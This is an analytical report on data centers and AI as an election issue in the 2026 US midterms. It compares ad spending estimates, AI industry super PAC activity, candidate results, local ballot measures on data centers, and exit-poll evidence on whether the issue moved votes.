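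Republicans used the same attack where they could. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany's ad claimed that "Data center David Crowley" would not roll back tax incentives. Meanwhile, a group supporting Crowley promised that he would stop data centers from driving up energy bills. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told NPR that the issue let Democrats talk about the environment, Republicans run against big corporations, and both parties talk about affordability.

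Governor's races accounted for about $32 million of NPR's total, compared with $8 million for the House and $5.3 million for the Senate. Even without Georgia, they accounted for more than the House and Senate combined. This fits the states' greater power over data center construction.

### Cheap ads in hundreds of races

The Absecon Group, a political strategy firm, counted 717 campaigns, from Senate races down to city councils, that had run ads mentioning data centers on YouTube or Meta's platforms. According to Greenwood, 685 of them took a clear position. Of these, 636 criticized data centers or wanted more regulation, and 10 defended them, which leaves 39 unexplained.

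Greenwood's party figures are 342 Democrats, 236 Republicans and 58 others. These total 636, so they probably cover only the critics of data centers, not all 717 campaigns. If so, Republicans were 37% of the critics, far more than their share of the money in most other counts. Republican candidates were willing to criticize data centers, but few spent large sums doing so.

The 717 campaigns spent an estimated $3.26 million in total, an average of about $4,500, but most spent less than $500. Five campaigns accounted for 43% of the money, led by Brown's with $437,238. An online ad that costs a few hundred dollars is only slightly better evidence of a candidate's priorities than a paragraph on a website. Absecon's count is better evidence of how widely the issue spread, especially in local races, which the *Post* may not have covered.

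A Pew Research Center analysis also included outside groups. *Political ads about data centers turn sharply negative, Pew analysis finds* (2026) puts spending on Facebook and Instagram ads about data centers at almost $12 million from July 27 to October 24. Lieb (2026), in *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers*, found that 57% of these ads opposed data centers, 3% supported them, and 40% did neither. Absecon found a much larger majority of critics, at least partly because it counted calls for regulation as opposition.

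The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, lists 136 races for Congress and governor in *The AI Election* (2026). In each, at least one side ran ads with what the group calls "tech accountability" messages between July 1 and October 30. That is about 27% of the roughly 500 races for those offices. The figure is the closest equivalent in advertising to the *Post*'s 40%, but the criteria differ. Tech Oversight searched for "data center," "big tech," "tech giant," "surveillance," "online safety" and similar phrases, so an ad about government surveillance could count even if it had nothing to do with AI, and the search might miss an ad about AI and jobs.

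The group identified 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones that ran ads about AI. Since these campaigns were in 136 races, both parties must have run such ads in 17 of them, or one in eight. The overlap was much greater in races for governor (7 of 19) than in House races (9 of 100).

Tech Oversight probably missed some ads, as it acknowledges, because its monitoring service leaves out some stations and all streaming television. It may have missed more Republican ads than Democratic ones because its search of online ads prioritized candidates and prominent groups, and the two groups it names, End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, mostly support Democrats.

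The group argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, so the number of Democrats using this one is "profound and decisive" evidence that it works. Testing does make expensive ads better evidence than websites, but campaigns also copy each other, and many of the smaller ones can't afford much testing. The group found the message in all the closest governor's races and 86% of the closest Senate races. Candidates in close races run more ads on every subject, so those percentages would be high for many other issues too.

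### The general election

Spending rose steeply in the autumn. According to AdImpact figures reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026), campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on data center ads in the general election by October 31, and nearly all of the ads were negative. Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. With the primaries over, there were no more contests like the one in Georgia, in which Republicans attacked another Republican over data centers.

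The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) reports that spending on all ads passed $7 billion for the cycle in late October. The $173 million for data center ads is 2.5% of that total, but the total includes the primaries. Data center ads made up roughly 4% of the approximately $4 billion spent after August 9. Their share had more than doubled since the summer.

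More than half of the money, about $95 million, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Texas has more planned data centers than any other state but had just over $11 million of these ads. In the two weeks to October 11, all advertising cost $96 million in the Texas Senate race and $100 million in Ohio's, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), so a lack of expensive races doesn't explain the difference. The opponents' records may explain it better. Husted had promoted data centers as lieutenant governor, while Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had paused new grid connections in August.

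Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio, and Republicans spent nothing. In the Philadelphia suburbs, one state legislative race had more than $4 million in such ads, split about evenly between the parties. Residents there had fought plans for a cluster of data centers.

Other subjects still got more airtime. The Wesleyan Media Project found that the cost of living and taxes remained the top issues in federal races in October. Mentions of government ethics reached their highest level in at least eight election cycles, appearing in 30% of pro-Democratic Senate airings and 28% of pro-Democratic House airings between September 7 and October 11 (Wesleyan Media Project, *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising*, 2026). Data center ads may have contributed to this, since many accused an opponent of doing favors for technology companies.

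### Advertising in favor of data centers

Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for any commercial that openly argued for data centers, and the firm could not identify one. In August, however, AdImpact had described a "positive spot" by the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas that linked data center growth to Abbott. The ad may have fallen outside the general election figures, or AdImpact may have overlooked it. Either way, such ads were extremely rare in the campaign.

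The industry did advertise outside individual races. By January, Meta had spent more than $6 million on television ads in state capitals and Washington, with the message that data centers create jobs (New York Times, *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers*, 2026). One ad showed a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa. Meta probably chose the capitals to reach the lawmakers who decide on tax breaks and grid rules, along with their staff.

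Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a bigger effort at the end of August. It had about $50 million and planned to begin with advertising, local organizing and research in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It also set up a super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose candidates, but told Axios that for now it would focus on issues rather than specific races. The group expected to expand its campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027, so much of the $50 million may have been meant for after the election. Even if the group had spent the full amount by November, the critics would have spent more than three times as much.

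### Why the totals differ

During the campaign, journalists and advocates quoted sums ranging from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions, but these sums measure different things. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes 220 ads that campaigns made at least partly with AI tools. The ads could be on any subject, so the $137 million does not measure spending on AI as a campaign issue. It is easy to confuse with the $140 million that Democrats spent on ads about data centers.

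Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that industry-backed groups had raised "hundreds of millions" of dollars to influence the debate over AI. The groups can keep that money or spend it on ads about other subjects.

| Total | What it covers | Period | Party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million | Broadcast ads with data centers as one of up to three main issues | 2026, to late August | 73% Democratic | AdImpact |
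| Over $45 million | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor and Congress | January to August | Nearly even | MPR News |
| $60 million | Ads on "tech accountability" and AI in races for governor and Congress | This election cycle | No breakdown | Tech Oversight |
| $140 million | Democratic ads about data centers | General election, to October 31 | Democratic | Otterbein and Thompson |
| $173 million | All ads about data centers | General election, to October 31 | 81% Democratic | Otterbein and Thompson |
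| "Hundreds of millions" | Money that industry-backed groups raised | The year to June | No breakdown | Axios |

The $45 million and $173 million figures overlap because some general election ads aired before September. If NPR and Axios defined data center ads the same way, total spending on them in 2026 was between $173 million and $218 million, plus any spending on primary ads for lower offices.

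Tech Oversight's $60 million estimate is harder to reconcile. It covers more than data centers, so it should be larger than Axios' figure for the same months. Tech Oversight attributes it only to "some estimates," and its staff had no access to AdImpact's data. The estimate is probably out of date or far too low.

### The AI super PACs

Leading the Future is the main super PAC favoring lighter AI regulation. Most of its money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants national AI standards instead of separate state laws, and opposes policies it thinks would "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. Axios reported in June that the group had raised over $100 million. By mid-July it had spent $23.5 million on congressional races through a network of super PACs that includes Think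 Big and American Mission, according to OpenSecrets figures in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

Its main opponent is Public First, whose affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws unless adequate federal safeguards are in place. In February the AI company Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, announced a $20 million contribution to the nonprofit. Super PACs in Public First Action's network, including Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by mid-July.

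Rouhandeh calls the two camps "pro-AI" and "AI-skeptic." These labels obscure the fact that an AI company also funds the AI-skeptic camp. He found that by late October the pro-AI camp had spent over $29 million in federal races, $18.5 million of it on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. The AI-skeptic camp had spent $21 million, including $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Husted was its biggest target.

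These sums must leave out some of the primaries. Rouhandeh found that only two candidates, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Carlos De La Cruz of Texas, had more than $1 million in support from skeptic groups. Yet by mid-June the Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $2.5 million on ads for Alex Bores in New York, the Wesleyan Media Project reported. Rouhandeh may have counted only candidates on the November ballot.

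Other technology money went through separate channels. Meta funded super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns data centers, gave more than $400 million in the midterms, far more than the AI super PACs raised. His interests go well beyond AI, so counting all of his donations as AI money would be misleading.

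Very little of this money paid for ads about AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and online ads "largely avoided" the subject. The super PACs therefore account for little of the growth in advertising about AI and data centers. Leading the Future had a reason to avoid the subject, since most voters wanted more regulation. Public First did not have that problem, but probably concluded that other issues moved more votes, as Ipsos' polling suggested.

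A super PAC can also influence AI policy without mentioning AI to voters. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the industry, told NPR that a major aim was to send a message to other candidates. A politician who sees a colleague lose after millions of dollars in attack ads may be more cautious about regulating AI, even if the ads never mentioned AI.

By contrast, two groups made AI the subject of their ads. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads against candidates of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

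Opponents also attacked candidates over industry money. Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who took over her late brother's seat in July, received $4.5 million from pro-AI groups, more than three times as much as any other candidate in Rouhandeh's count. A group supporting Democrats then ran an ad calling her "Data Center Darline" and claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign."

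### The Bores primary

The AI super PACs' most expensive test was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future made him its top target and warned in an early ad that AI laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." Most of the network's later advertising did not discuss AI.

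Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $23 million for and against Bores, according to WYSU. Other technology money brings the total to more than $29 million. That total includes $3.3 million supporting Bores from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen started.

Bores said that his opponents in the industry had spent over $10 million. If that is right, up to $13 million of the $23 million was on his side, before counting Larsen's contribution. He may therefore have had at least as much AI money behind him as against him. The advertising figures alone suggest something similar. By June 14, Think Big had spent over $2.7 million on ads attacking him, while Jobs and Democracy and You Can Push Back had spent about $4.3 million on ads promoting him. (These sums are lower than the others because they leave out mail, text messages and the last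 nine days.)

On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, and ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on data centers, a tougher position than Bores's. Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores, but the nominee was no closer to its views.

The attacks also probably did not decide the race. A group called Stand for New York had spent $7 million on ads for Lasher by mid-June, more than twice what Think Big had spent against Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin had a stake in that explanation, and a little-known candidate with millions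 of dollars in ads supporting him would probably have risen in the polls anyway. But Bores lost narrowly to another sponsor of the same law, which made the result a weak warning to other politicians, if the attacks were meant as one.

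## The November 2026 results: candidates and local ballot measures

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3, gaining at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. Nationally, 56.3% of voters chose a Democrat for the House and 42.1% chose a Republican, a lead of about 14 points. Republicans had led by 2.6 points in 2024, so the margin shifted by almost 17 points.

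In a year like that, nearly any Democrat could expect to do much better than usual, including those who campaigned against data centers. To stand out, a result has to differ from the 17-point shift, or from what other Democrats got in the same state on the same day. The table makes both comparisons for six contests in which data centers were prominent. (Republicans also won the national House vote by almost 3 points in 2022, so results from 2022 and 2024 are about equally good starting points.)

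| Contest | Result | Earlier result in the state | Shift toward Democrats | Another statewide contest that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa (D) beat Greg Abbott by 7.1 points | Abbott won by 10.9 in 2022 | 18 points | Attorney general: Democrat by 6.4 |
| Ohio governor | Amy Acton (D) beat Vivek Ramaswamy by 8.4 | Trump won by 11 in 2024 | 19 points | Attorney general: Democrat by 1.2 |
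| Georgia governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms (D) beat Rick Jackson by 8.7 | Republican won by 7.5 in 2022 | 16 points | Secretary of state: Democrat by 11.4 |
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown (D) beat Jon Husted by 5.3 | Trump won by 11 in 2024 | 16 points | Attorney general: Democrat by 1.2 |
| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews (D) beat Darline Graham by 4.5 | Trump won by 17.9 in 2024 | 22 points | Governor: Republican by 4.5 |
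| Michigan Senate | Abdul El-Sayed (D) beat Mike Rogers by 7.1 | Democrat beat Rogers by 0.3 in 2024 | 7 points | Governor: Democrat by 10.9 |

Annie Andrews's defeat of Darline Graham in South Carolina stands out most. Graham's late brother Lindsey had won the same seat by 10.3 points in 2020 (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). Andrews's "Data Center Darline" ads portrayed Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about his data center than about living costs, according to Newsweek. At least 83,000 people voted for Andrews but not for the Democrat running for governor. Some of them may have been reacting to data centers, but Graham also had few of an incumbent's usual advantages because she had held the seat for less than four months.

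Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium, was the first Democrat to win the governorship of Texas since 1990. But Democrats won every statewide office on the Texas ballot, and her margin exceeded the party's margin for attorney general by less than a point. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the office of agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere were worried about their water (ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026)). His explanation is hard to test because so many other Texas Democrats ended similar losing streaks that night.

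In Ohio, Acton and Brown both did clearly better than other Democrats. The party's House candidates led by 3.1 points statewide, and its candidate for attorney general won by only 1.2. Acton and Brown also had advantages unrelated to data centers. Brown had already represented Ohio in the Senate for three terms. *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad* (Skinner, 2026) reports that both parties criticized Ramaswamy for a late ad in which Acton's estranged mother disputed her account of her childhood. Measured from Trump's 2024 margin, Brown's gain was about the same as the national shift, even though Democrats had spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in the state.

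The Georgia and Michigan results look ordinary or worse. Bottoms, a former mayor of Atlanta who promised a moratorium, won by a smaller margin than the Democrat running for secretary of state, an office that has nothing to do with data centers. El-Sayed ran almost 4 points behind his party's candidate for governor and had the smallest shift of the six. He and Rogers had both backed a moratorium in Michigan, so data centers may have made little difference in their race.

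### Critics who lost

Rogers, Abbott and Ramaswamy turned against data centers during the summer but still lost. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany lost the race for governor after attacking David Crowley as "Data Center David." Crowley had opposed any moratorium, but Tiffany's pressure led him to support one, along with an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. In Nebraska, the independent Dan Osborn, who had signed the AI Pact, lost his Senate race.

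The research group Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning governors in races the Associated Press had called supported tighter regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. These figures are useful for predicting policy, but they don't show that the positions helped anyone win. Many contests had critics on both sides, so many critics were bound to win, and the group didn't report how many losing candidates held the same positions.

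The morning after the election, Newsweek went further and concluded that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. It cited the 15 House Republicans known to have lost, of whom 13, or 87%, were "boosters" on its scorecard. That figure supports the conclusion only if boosters were a smaller share of the House Republicans who kept their seats. The count was also early, since Republicans ended up with at least 45 fewer seats. For the Senate, the article describes two of five defeated Republicans as "60 percent" rather than 40%. Newsweek may have counted Graham as the third because of her donations from the AI industry, which are not part of her score.

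Television ads mentioning data centers cost more than $380 million, according to AdImpact figures cited by ABC News. AdImpact had counted $173 million for the general election by October 31. The larger figure probably includes primaries, contests for lower offices and ads that mentioned data centers only in passing.

### The local ballot measures

On November 3, towns and counties in 10 states voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46. It received about 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes overall and 77% in the median contest. Lundry (2026), who built a tracker to follow the results, reports these totals in *Data Center Doldrums*. The tracker treats a no vote on allowing a data center as a vote to restrict, so that differently worded questions can be added together (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*,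 2026). The counts were not yet certified.

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, lists slightly fewer measures than Lundry, with 40 of 41 going against data centers. The single exception is the same in both lists. Much of the difference between the lists is in Maine, where Lundry has seven moratoriums and Bonatesta three. Maine's secretary of state doesn't report the results of local questions, so anyone compiling a list has to ask each town.

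| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project or site | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rule on development | 5 | 51% |
| Financial condition on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

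The most common kind of measure was a ban on data centers above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts. That is about as much electricity as 20,000 homes use, so these bans keep out large AI centers but allow small ones that serve a hospital or a bank. Four Ohio communities (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury) passed such bans, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The only financial measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to give the community a financial guarantee before they can get certain tax breaks.

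Several of the votes overruled local officials. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings to allow data centers on about 546 acres of rural land. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn each rezoning. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected the village's terms with the company EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant.

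Larger places voted the same way. In Morgan County, Illinois, more than 10,000 people voted and 88% favored restriction. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83% voted to lock in the city's ban, with some ballots still uncounted. Neighboring Monterey Park had voted for its own ban in June. Bonatesta counts six local votes on data centers earlier in 2026, all in favor of limits.

Voters sided against data centers in 46 of the 47 measures. People who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no, but that can't explain the results, because a yes vote meant restriction in 34 of the measures and yes won 33 of those. The other 13 measures would have allowed data centers, and voters rejected them all.

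### Did it matter whether the ballot named data centers?

Lundry argues that the wording of the ballot measures affected the results. The side favoring restrictions averaged 76% of the vote in the 38 measures whose text used the words "data center," compared with 64% in the nine that didn't.

But five of those nine were the general rules on development in the table, which averaged only 51%. All nine averaged 64%, so the other four must have averaged about 80% ((9 × 64 − 5 × 51) / 4), slightly more than the measures that did name data centers. The four were probably Wilmington's rezonings, which the ballot described only as a change from residential to industrial use. After months of argument, voters there would have known the land was for data centers.

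So the whole gap comes from the five general rules, which differ from the other measures in more than their wording. One of them, in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. It passed with 55%. Another was a zoning measure in Sprigg Township, Ohio, which had no zoning, so residents could not influence a company's plans for a data center on the site of a former power plant. Zoning also limits what everyone else can do with their land, and the measure passed with 53% of 627 votes. A resident could dislike data centers and still vote against either rule. Isolating the effect of the wording would require putting the same rule to voters in two versions, only one of which named data centers.

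The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Trapnell describes this as cutting red tape, but the vote left existing rules unchanged. This measure also covered large industrial projects in general, not only data centers, so the result doesn't show whether voters welcomed a data center or disliked requiring an outside review for every factory. With so few voters, it is weak evidence about other places.

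### Places that vote and places that don't

The United States has almost 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and only a few dozen voted on data centers in November. A measure gets on the ballot when residents gather signatures or local officials put it there, and neither is likely unless someone has proposed a data center or people expect a proposal. Organizers also prefer campaigns they think they can win. The count therefore leaves out places that were happy to have a data center or never thought about one. No more than about 0.2% of the roughly 119 million people who took part in the national election voted on these measures.

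For these reasons, 46 wins out of 47 doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would restrict data centers if they voted. The size of the majorities is probably less misleading. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building data centers, and national exit polls found that about three-quarters of voters opposed having one in their community. The majorities in the towns that voted were close to both figures. These towns also voted on the day of a general election, when turnout is far higher than in a special vote on a single zoning question, so a small group of activists could not have produced these results alone.

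It would be a bigger stretch to read the measures as support for a national halt. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Nearly all of the November measures concerned the voters' own town or county, where opposition is highest.

The local ballot measures are strong evidence of what these voters thought about data centers but very weak evidence of how much the issue mattered to them relative to others, because they could vote for a measure without giving up anything else they wanted.

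### What the winners can do

Most of the winners take office in January 2027, so by early December they could do little more than plan. Mansoor (2026) notes in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all promised moratoriums. Whether they can keep those promises depends mostly on their legislatures.

Democrats will control at least 50 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers, which they last did before the 2010 elections. But in all three of these states, Republicans still hold at least one chamber:

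- In Texas, Democrats won the House but not the Senate. Hinojosa takes office on January 19. Abbott's pause on grid connections was an order to regulators, so she may be able to extend it without a new law, but repealing the industry's tax breaks would take Republican votes.
- In Ohio, Republicans kept the House by 53 seats to 46 and also kept the Senate. They lost the three-fifths majority in the House that they would need to override Acton's vetoes. She can block bills that favor data centers but can't pass a moratorium alone.
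- In Georgia, Democrats took the House, and Republicans kept the Senate by a single seat. Democrats also won control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates the state's main electric utility, so it can change what data centers pay for power whatever the legislature does.

New laws are more likely in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan, where Democrats won full control of the state government. Two days after the election, Crowley told the Associated Press that his proposals for Wisconsin might require developers to disclose more about their water and energy use, make sure a community supports a project before it goes ahead, and protect households and taxpayers from the energy costs. The examples ABC News gives do not include the moratorium he had come to support during the campaign. Pennsylvania's Democrats will have to decide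 whether to keep the sales tax exemption that Josh Shapiro left in place in August.

The election changed less in Washington than the size of the Democratic majorities suggests. Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate, including two allied independents. They need 60 to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills, and 67 to override a veto. President Trump still supports the industry, so a federal moratorium is very unlikely while he is in office. A narrower law on electricity bills has a better chance because both parties say they want one, though Husted's bill on the subject, the Ratepayer Protection Act, failed to pass before the election.

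### Companies and markets

On November 5, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked federal, state and local governments for "clear rules for how the industry builds." A company that expects regulation anyway has good reasons to ask for it, because one set of clear rules is easier to plan around than dozens of local bans, and asking early gives the company some influence over the rules.

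The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, made a similar point about trust but also warned about moratoriums. Dan Diorio, one of its officials, said the industry expected the winners to try to keep their promises, and that the resulting moratoriums could cost communities tax revenue and payments from technology companies. That would be a real loss for a small county that wants a project, but the warning is less likely to persuade places like Wilmington, where voters rejected the rezonings after months of hearing about the benefits.

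Investors also had reason to worry, because the high prices of technology stocks depend partly on companies being able to build data centers quickly. ABC News reports that on November 5 the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell to 11% below its earlier level. That decline took more than one day, and some or most of it may have come before the election, so it doesn't show how investors reacted to the results.

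Local votes continued after November. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled two December referendums on bonds for data center projects. Mandan, North Dakota, about 200 miles west of Harwood, scheduled a vote for the same month on whether to prohibit data centers. Unlike Harwood's measure, Mandan's refers to data centers by name.

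## Whether the issue moved votes

Voters choosing a senator, unlike those voting on a local ballot measure, had to weigh data centers against grocery prices, the war in Iran and President Trump. Exit polls come closer to measuring that choice because pollsters ask people who have just voted what influenced them.

### What voters told pollsters

In the NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their community. Lundry reports that CBS News also found 76% opposed, with 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans against. The two networks have traditionally shared one exit poll, so both figures probably come from the same survey.

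The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey, found about three-quarters opposed. It sampled about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). For the 2025 edition, the polling firm SSRS surveyed registered voters online and by phone during the last two weeks of the campaign, according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025).

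These results are hard to compare with earlier polls because the questions differed. In September the Associated Press published a survey of 3,424 adults that its polling partner, NORC, had conducted on July 6–24. About six in ten supported limiting the number of new data centers, including most Democrats and most Republicans (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). That figure and the 76% opposition found in November don't establish a rise, because a person can support a national limit and still want the local project, or the reverse. POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) gives better evidence of a late rise because its poll repeated the same question. Half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of home in October, up from 28% in January.

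NBC also asked how much AI and data centers had mattered in people's vote for Congress. For 56% they were either a crucial factor (23%) or a major one (33%). Christian Britschgi's article *It Was a Data Center Election After All*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the election, is based on this finding. Its subheading says a majority called data centers "a top issue," but the text more accurately says "either crucial or a major factor."

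In the NBC poll, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor, but 90% said the same of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter put almost four of the five issues in the top two categories. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), Jennifer De Pinto also wrote that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue."

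About one in four people in the AP Voter Poll called AI data centers crucial to their vote, almost the same as NBC's 23% when "crucial" and "major" answers are counted separately. Roughly half said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

### Why the answers range from 57% to 3%

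The polling company TrueDot.ai tested the effect of question wording in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters, dated October 29. It randomly split the sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence.

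With almost 1,000 people in each half, chance can't explain a gap of 24 points. The direct question is worded as if data centers had some influence and only the amount is in doubt, while the yes-or-no question makes it easy to say they had none. The 33% isn't necessarily the true figure, because some people with a weak but real reason probably answered no, thinking the question was about a decisive reason.

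TrueDot also asked voters to name the most important issue in their vote. Only 3% chose data centers, which ranked 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the survey, and it builds data centers and would prefer voters not to care much about them. But an NBC News poll in October also found that 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. In July, Pew let voters name any subject they wanted to hear candidates discuss, and fewer than 4% named AI or data centers.

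In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, respondents could mark several subjects as among the highest priorities for the next Congress. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters chose lowering the cost of living, about four in ten chose new laws regulating AI, and about three in ten chose ending military aid to Israel. AI and data centers also came ahead of Israel in the *Post*'s ranking of issues on campaign websites, although the survey's question about aid covers only one side of the Israel issue.

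| What the pollster asked | AI or data centers | Cost of living or the economy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much candidates' positions influenced your vote (TrueDot, direct question) | 57% "a lot" or "some" | Not reported | Lundry |
| Crucial or major factor in your vote (NBC exit poll) | 56% | 89% | Lundry |
| One of the highest priorities for Congress (AP-NORC, October) | About 40%, for new AI laws | About 80% | Sanders and Catalini |
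| Whether positions influenced your vote, then how much (TrueDot) | 33% "a lot" or "some" | Not reported | Lundry |
| Crucial to your vote (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% | About 50% | Lundry; EconoTimes |
| What Washington should prioritize in 2027 (TrueDot) | 10% | 38% | Lundry |
| Most important issue in your vote (TrueDot) | 3% | Not reported | Lundry |
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC, October) | 3% | The largest group | Reason |

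Polls that ask about each issue separately give high figures because respondents can call several issues important. When respondents can choose only one issue, all but the leading issues get low figures. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten respondents to the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

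None of these questions asks whether people would have voted differently if data centers had never come up. A lifelong Democrat who strongly opposes data centers can truthfully call them crucial and still have voted Democratic as usual.

### How opponents of data centers voted

De Pinto concludes that opposition to data centers "benefited Democratic candidates," because most opponents backed Democrats. In Ohio, CBS News (2026) also found that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Sherrod Brown. But Democratic voters were already more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have backed Democratic candidates even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

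Democrats won 56.3% of the national House vote and Republicans 42.1%. Suppose each party's voters held the same views as its supporters in the exit poll, where 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. Then roughly 49% of all voters opposed one and voted Democratic, and 26% opposed one and voted Republican. The total, 75%, is close to the 76% the poll found. Democrats would have won voters opposed to a local data center by about 65% to 35%. That 30-point lead would appear whatever the reason the parties' supporters differed in their opinions, so it doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

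In POLITICO's October poll about hypothetical candidates, 47% of people said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a data center. Ten months earlier, supporting construction had given a candidate a slight advantage. The change is real evidence that the politics of data centers had reversed. The 47% is much weaker evidence that opposing a data center gains votes, because people who always vote Democratic can say they are "more likely" to support such a candidate, and the question included nothing else about the candidate.

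### The case for a data center election

Several writers, including Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed part of the Democratic victory to voter anger over data centers. Britschgi argued this more fully in *Reason*. He supports data centers and calls the opposition a "moral panic," so he had no reason to want this conclusion.

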